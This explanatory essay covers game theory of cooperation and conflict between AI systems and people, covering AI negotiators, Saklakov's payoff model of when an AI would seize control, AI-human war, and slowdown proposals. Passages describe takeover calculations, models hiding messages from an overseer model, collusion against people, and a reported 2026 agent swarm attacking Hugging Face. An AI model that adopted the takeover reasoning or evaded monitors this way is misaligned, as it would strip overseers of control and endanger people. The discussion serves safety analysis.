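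*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, by William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), gives an example. In the game with sealed bags, suppose an extortioner sends a full bag 80% of the time after receiving a full one, and always sends an empty bag after receiving an empty one. A partner who always sends full bags averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the extortioner averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, whereas two honest traders would get 2 each.

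Both still do better than the 1 they would get by always cheating each other, but the extortioner gets 1.2 more and the partner only 0.6 more. Over a long game, the rule keeps this ratio at two to one whatever the partner does. The partner can only earn more by increasing the extortioner's gain by twice as much, so a partner who learns by trial and error will end up sending full bags every time.

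Press and Dyson noted that a partner who understands what the extortioner is doing can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. The partner then gives up 0.6 a round, while the extortioner gives up 1.2.

Extortion does badly when it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each sends back fewer full bags than it received, until neither sends any and both get 1. An honest trader who meets an extortioner still gets 1.6, so honesty can spread. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortioners don't last in evolving populations, and Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found the same year that generous strategies do well in large ones.

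That is less reassuring for people dealing with AI systems, because people and AI systems would not be a single population. Also in 2013, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortion can succeed when two separate populations adapt to each other. The population that changes more slowly gains, because the other adjusts to its demands. A fast learner could therefore lose to a slower opponent, unless it understood the contest well enough to deliberately refuse to adjust.

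### When stronger models bargain with weaker ones

AI agents of unequal ability have already bargained over real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without checking back. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

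On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. But with so few people, the test could have missed a real preference. The losses were also hypothetical, because the goods people actually exchanged were those traded in one of the markets where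 everyone had Opus.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with simulated users. The agents bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they got about 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 got when selling to itself. Weaker buyers paid roughly 2% more. The paper describes the sellers as earning 9.5% less, but that figure is based on prices, so their profits would fall by more. For example, a seller with costs of $80 who gets $90.50 instead of $100 loses almost half the profit. Some buyers also revealed their budgets, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the list price.

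A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when they swapped roles. But Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to top models from other companies. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its results.

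One reason may be that models don't make good use of the information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but didn't reliably get better terms, and opening offers largely determined final agreements.

The models also split the gains more evenly than theory predicts. In the supply-contract experiment, a buyer who lost much more from delay than the seller should in theory have received about 13% of the gains, but the AI buyers received 40%. If this comes from poor strategy or a habit of splitting evenly, better bargainers may leave weaker parties with less.

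### Would a powerful AI confront people or live alongside them?

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) argues that a capable AI whose goals give no weight to human interests would usually want to seize control. In the model, the AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability per step. The AI can instead take over, which deducts a one-time amount from its reward but always works and ends the risk of shutdown.

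Suppose the AI values each step's reward 99% as much as the previous one's, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step. Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. Taking over is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus any losses from the takeover, so the AI takes over if those losses are below 48.75. A less patient AI has less to gain, so if it values each step's reward only 90% as much as the previous one's, it takes over only if the losses are below about 3.7, even when the risk of shutdown is 10% per step.

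Saklakov concludes that once taking over is no worse for the AI than not doing so, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who see this will try to shut the AI down first. An aligned AI never takes over in the model, but only because Saklakov defines an aligned AI as one that would lose too much from confrontation to choose it.

The opposing argument is that powerful agents with different goals usually find ways to coexist. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, possibly because the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees for their pollination, keep away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. Rival companies usually look for new customers instead of trying to destroy each other. An AI might likewise find people useful, or decide that fighting them isn't worth the trouble. Greater capability would give it better ways to attack people, but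 also to trade with them or avoid them.

We can't infer much about the odds from these examples. Most species survive alongside people because they have little that people want, but an AI might want the land and energy that people depend on. Indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest animals whose habitat people cleared. Even the bees are safe partly because people have no cheap replacement for them.

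Changing Saklakov's assumptions one at a time shows what separates the two views:

| Version of the example | Staying under control | Taking over, before its cost | When taking over pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.25 | 99 | If it costs less than 48.75 |
| A takeover fails half the time, and the AI is then shut down | 50.25 | 49.5 | Never |
| The AI earns half as much without people's help | 50.25 | 49.5 | Never |
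| People cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step | 91 | 99 | If it costs less than 8 |

Confrontation is a much less obvious choice for an AI that might lose or that needs people. But a more capable AI would be more likely to win and would probably need people less, so greater capability could remove both protections.

The last row is a kind of bargain, in which people make peace more attractive to the AI by giving up some of their power to shut it down. The model excludes this bargain because it fixes the shutdown risk in advance. The bargain could prevent a fight, but it would move people towards the bottom of the earlier table, where peace is close to surrender. The AI would also have to trust them not to change their minds.

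### What could protect the weaker side?

Law would protect B's farm if a court could stop A from seizing it. Law might also give an AI a reason to keep the peace. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose in a conflict. But a court can restrain A only if someone can enforce its rulings against A. Several AI systems of similar strength might enforce rulings for one another, since each would need protection from the rest.

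They might also make laws that protect only themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carole Pateman and Charles Mills argue that men and white people have maintained agreements of this kind, often implicit, to dominate those they left out.

Weak parties can gain power by joining together. Suppose five of them have no chance against A alone but an even chance as a group. Together they could get half of the 100, or 10 each. But A could offer one of them 15 to leave, and if the other four can't win without that member, A keeps 85. A coalition therefore needs some way to hold its members to their promises. Saklakov warns that human groups competing to control an AI could cause a similar problem by offering it rewards for loyalty.

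Someone with nothing to offer a coalition needs a protector. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she treats his dog as having moral standing. The dog is then safe as long as Bob cares about it and has something Jane wants.

The stronger party might also protect the weaker one as a form of insurance. People who don't know whether they will become disabled have a selfish reason to support decent care for disabled people. An AI knows it will never be human, but it may expect newer systems to overtake it, which would give it some reason to support a rule that protects the weak. The newer systems would still have to choose to follow that rule.

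Equal access to good delegates would help with everyday bargaining. In *Project Deal*, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although these averages cover different items. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19% of the time, while the strongest group almost never did. A simple software check that rejected any contract with an expected loss could protect people who can't afford the best model from the worst mistakes. People who don't notice their losses would need someone to compare their prices with what others get.

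Equally capable AI negotiators don't give the parties they represent equal bargaining power, because one party may be under more pressure to reach a deal quickly. When models from the same family negotiated supply contracts, buyers got about 67% of the gains if delay hurt the seller more, but only about 26% if delay hurt the buyer more.

People bargaining with a far more capable AI would need delegates about as capable as that AI. They would have to trust these delegates without being able to follow most of what the delegates did. If the delegates had more in common with the AI than with the people they represented, the delegates and the AI could agree on terms that suited them both and left people with very little.

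## Which kinds of cooperation failure could be catastrophic?

Most of the failures described so far would do limited damage. A company whose delegate holds out for too much loses one sale and can send a better delegate next time. A failure is catastrophic if it kills a great many people or permanently ends humanity's control over its own future.

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI systems into three classes: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't. They warn that greater capability may worsen conflict, and that warning applies to collusion too.

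| Scenario | How the parties' interests relate | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automated systems set off an accident | Almost nobody gains from it | Mostly miscoordination |
| Developers cut safety to stay ahead | Each gains by racing, but all lose if all race | Conflict |
| A state or an AI attacks before its rival grows stronger | Both prefer a deal, but can't rely on it | Conflict |
| One side carries out a threat | Both would have preferred to avoid it | Conflict |
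| One side wants the other destroyed | They may agree on nothing | None |
| AI systems work together against people | The systems agree with each other but not with people | Collusion |

A war with an enemy that would not accept any deal falls outside all three classes, because no available outcome would be better for both sides. Greater capability would only make such an enemy more dangerous.

### Accidents at machine speed

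On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, though they didn't cause it. The crash happened too fast for the people in charge to respond. A similar spiral among systems that run power grids or weapons could do far more harm.

Hammond and colleagues also showed that agents with a shared goal can get in each other's way. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2.

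More capable agents would probably avoid most such accidents. They could notice that another car follows different rules, or recognise a market spiral before joining it. But agents built on the same model might all recognise the spiral and sell at the same moment, like the drivers who all reacted to the same traffic warning.

Speed also creates a social dilemma. A trading agent that stops to think loses money to one that doesn't, so each firm wants its own agent to act quickly even if every firm would be safer with slower ones. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when a system's behaviour crosses some threshold, much as trading paused during the 2010 crash.

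People don't always stop an automated system's mistake when they have the chance. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it. A system that identified planes more accurately could have prevented those deaths without any change in incentives.

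### Races that erode safety

Suppose two AI developers share a market worth 100. If both are careful, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market. Each developer that races adds 5 percentage points to that risk, but a developer that races alone takes 70% of the market. On average, they earn:

| | Column is careful | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is careful** | 45, 45 | 25.5, 59.5 |
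| **Row races** | 59.5, 25.5 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, racing brings a developer 14.5 more.

So far the developers have counted only their lost sales. If each also counted the catastrophe as a loss of more than 290, both would be careful without any agreement, because 5% of 290 is 14.5. But if they thought racing added only 1 percentage point to the risk, they would have to count the catastrophe as a loss of more than 1,730. Better forecasting would help developers see how much danger they are adding, but it wouldn't make them care about the losses that fall on everyone else.

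The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have debated how far such races are a problem of cooperation. Critch described futures in which competing companies adopt AI systems that are more capable but less reliably aligned, until people lose control of the economy. Christiano replied that in every such story some other problem causes the harm, and cooperation is one of several ways to deal with it. In these futures, the AI systems don't do what their own users want, and even the companies' shareholders can't collect their profits. If aligning each system with its user were easy, companies wouldn't have to choose between alignment and capability.

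Critch answered that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. A company will release a system once it is reliable enough to serve the company's own stakeholders. That may happen long before such systems are reliable enough for people to keep control of a world full of them.

Christiano and Critch disagreed less about the value of cooperation in general. Christiano thought improving it was a better investment than giving people bigger brains but a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate, since all three also bring future problems closer. Critch agreed, but cautioned that some beliefs come true because people hold them, so people who become better at predicting betrayal may also betray each other more.

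Christiano seems right about the source of the danger, because racing in the example would be harmless if it didn't add to the risk. But even perfectly faithful agents can leave the people they serve with almost the worst possible result, as the earlier delegation examples showed. Making AI systems easy to align would remove one important reason to race, but others would remain, such as wanting to reach a decisive military technology first.

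### Wars to stop a rival's AI

A state that built superintelligence first might become so strong that nobody could hold it to its past promises. That prospect would give its rivals an unusually strong form of the reason for preventive war described earlier.

Suppose A and B would normally split a prize of 100 equally, but A is building an AI that may let it take everything. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the prize and loses 10 in the fighting, so it expects 40. If B waits, it gets 50 if A's project fails and nothing if it succeeds. B should therefore attack if it thinks the project is more than 20% likely to succeed.

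A could promise to share the prize anyway. If B thought A was 50% likely to keep that promise, it would attack only if the project was more than 40% likely to succeed. The damage from war matters even more. If fighting would make B lose 40 instead of 10, B would tolerate an 80% chance that A succeeds, even if it didn't believe A's promise at all.

Better forecasting could cause this war as easily as prevent it. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to succeed would be less willing to attack once it knew the truth, but one that had underestimated its rival would be more willing. A rival's progress is hard to check from outside. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, and a developer can keep its best models secret.

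Country A could reassure country B by building an AI that refuses to help A overpower other countries. B would have to inspect that AI and also make sure A had no other AI. Lie detectors could show whether A's leaders intend to keep a treaty, but those leaders might later change their minds or lose office.

### Could people and AI systems reach a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies bargaining theory to people and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly equal power. Both sides would usually prefer a deal to a war, but Goldstein expects three obstacles to a deal to be worse than they are between human states.

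One possible cause of war between people and AIs is disagreement about who would win. No one has ever fought such a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test is little evidence of an AI's military strength. People might also be overconfident because they see AI systems as obedient tools. If the two sides were competing for a prize worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, people who were certain of victory could make a deal only with an AI that put its own chances at 20% or less.

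Another obstacle is that AI systems may gain power quickly and in sudden jumps. Many of the things the two sides would bargain over also affect their power, so even a partial concession shifts the balance a little. For example, an AI becomes weaker in every later negotiation if it accepts an off-switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself.

Goldstein's last obstacle is a lack of focal points that could keep a war limited. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or refrained from using gas, partly because each side had something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities.

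In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. This is a stag hunt in which each side needs to be at least 50% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Both sides would keep to a limited war if each expected the other to, so the problem is one of equilibrium selection, although Goldstein calls it a commitment problem. Greater capability could therefore help the two sides agree on new limits that make sense for both, but even a side that planned to break the limits would want its enemy to believe it would keep them.

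To give both sides something similar to lose, Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. Other suggestions include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast AI systems improve, trade between people and AI systems, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. Some of these could backfire, because an AI with its own land and income might have more to lose from a war but would also be better able to fight one.

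Goldstein accepts that the analysis doesn't apply to an AI far stronger than people, because it would no more negotiate with people than people negotiate with anthills. Better measurement or clever limits on warfare would then matter much less than whether the AI cared about people at all.

### Threats that someone carries out

Suppose criminals threaten to shut down a power grid unless a government pays them. They want the money and gain nothing from a blackout, so if they have to cause one, their plan has failed too.

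During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Such a threat is most believable when nobody can call it off, but that also prevents anyone from stopping a launch triggered by a false alarm. Hammond and colleagues point out that making threats more believable gives governments a reason to hand such decisions to AI.

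Greater capability would reduce some of the danger. A better warning system would raise fewer false alarms, and a better forecaster would make fewer threats against targets that won't give in. But two sides could still get into a commitment race and bind themselves to incompatible demands. Skill at attacking computer systems would make threats easier to carry out, and reliable promises would make some threats more profitable. Victims of ransomware, for example, are more willing to pay if the criminals can prove they will restore the data.

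Clifton describes surrogate goals, a proposal to make failed threats less destructive. Developers would design an AI to respond to a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, the same way it responds to threats against what its overseers care about. Someone who wanted to extort the AI could then threaten to simulate clouds, and if the threat failed, the result would be simulated clouds instead of, say, a blackout. This works only if the extorter believes the AI will respond the same way. The AI also must not become more willing to give in, because that would attract more threats.

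### When AI systems cooperate against people

Unlike most cooperation problems, collusion causes harm when the agents succeed in cooperating. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Drivers paid more, but the amounts were small. AI systems that cooperated to escape human control could do much greater harm.

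Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two work together. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable overseer model looked for signs of secret communication. GPT-2 never got a message through, GPT-3.5 did 18% of the time, and GPT-4 did 26% of the time. The success rate rose when the two communicating models shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, and the experimenters told them to hide messages, so the experiment shows growing ability but did not test whether models would do this without being told to.

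In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more skilled swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

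AI systems would face cooperation problems of their own in acting against people. They would need to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that none of them would reveal it. Goldstein compares them to a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets, who can hold them off if they can't act together. Developers could make such cooperation harder by deliberately making AI systems different from one another.

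But that would also make useful cooperation harder. An AI that can inspect another and prove that it will keep a promise could use those abilities to help prevent a war or to plan a revolt. The danger that greater capability adds here depends mostly on whether the systems are inclined to act against people.

### Weapons may arrive before trust

Clifton argues that AI systems may be able to start a destructive war well before they can make promises that others can check, because the two require different skills.

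To bind itself to a deal, an AI might need to redesign its own mind or build a successor that its rival can inspect. The rival would need to understand that design well enough to spot a trick, and both would need to foresee which conflicts were coming. Attacking power grids or designing weapons may require none of these skills. If the destructive skills come first, early AI systems could be hardly better than people at making reliable deals but much better at causing damage.

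Even an AI that could build a trustworthy successor might decide not to, for fear of falling behind. Each side could then prefer to stay secretive, although both would be safer if both became transparent.

The argument depends on the order in which these skills arrive, which Clifton doesn't claim to know. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can already cause some damage, but breaking into a company is far easier than winning a war. AI could also help people verify agreements before it becomes capable of starting wars by itself.

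If Clifton is right about the order, the danger is greatest at an intermediate level of capability, so further progress could increase it before reducing it. People could reduce the danger by developing inspection tools early. Clifton also suggests preparing instructions for the people who oversee AI systems, so that they discourage hasty commitments before these become irreversible. Both measures would take time, and AI developers have recently been arguing about how to get more time.

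### A live case: slowing down AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

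Amodei proposed such a slowdown in September. In late November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

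The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law and steps Anthropic would take on its own. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

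The companies share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and both say that some kind of limit is necessary. Announcing a plan may still not be enough, because each would gain by continuing while the other waited. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

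Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. This changes companies' incentives without a law. But Amodei admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

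The promised delays may buy less time than they seem to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the true figure may be slightly higher. Waiting periods would do more if developers kept them up as AI took over its own development:

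| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the effect is so small because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Their estimate comes from the same group's model of AI progress, so it isn't independent confirmation. These figures also measure only lost time, not what Anthropic might achieve in six weeks of work on security and alignment.

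Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures would add nearly that much time. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic's promise to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Longer delays would increase the temptation to cheat, so the companies would need to check on each other. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. An evaluator could easily confirm that a large training run hasn't started, but it would be harder to prove that nobody had used a new model for forbidden research, particularly if the same experiment could improve both safety and capability.

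Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Everyone could compare that number, but a developer could keep it steady and still make a model more capable by training it to carry out tasks. Companies might also favour whichever measure restricted their rivals most. They would then have the same problem as the two companies with different file formats, even if they all wanted to slow down.

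Better measurement wouldn't force anyone to cooperate. Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles that only governments can remove. His proposed law would provide the enforcement that the companies lack, at least inside the United States, by letting the government block dangerous training and releases.

Cooperation with China is harder. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls on it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

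Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it needs many years, while Amodei is more optimistic about what a year or two could achieve. But Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless that lead grows, even a slowdown of a year or two would require either China's cooperation or a willingness to fall behind.
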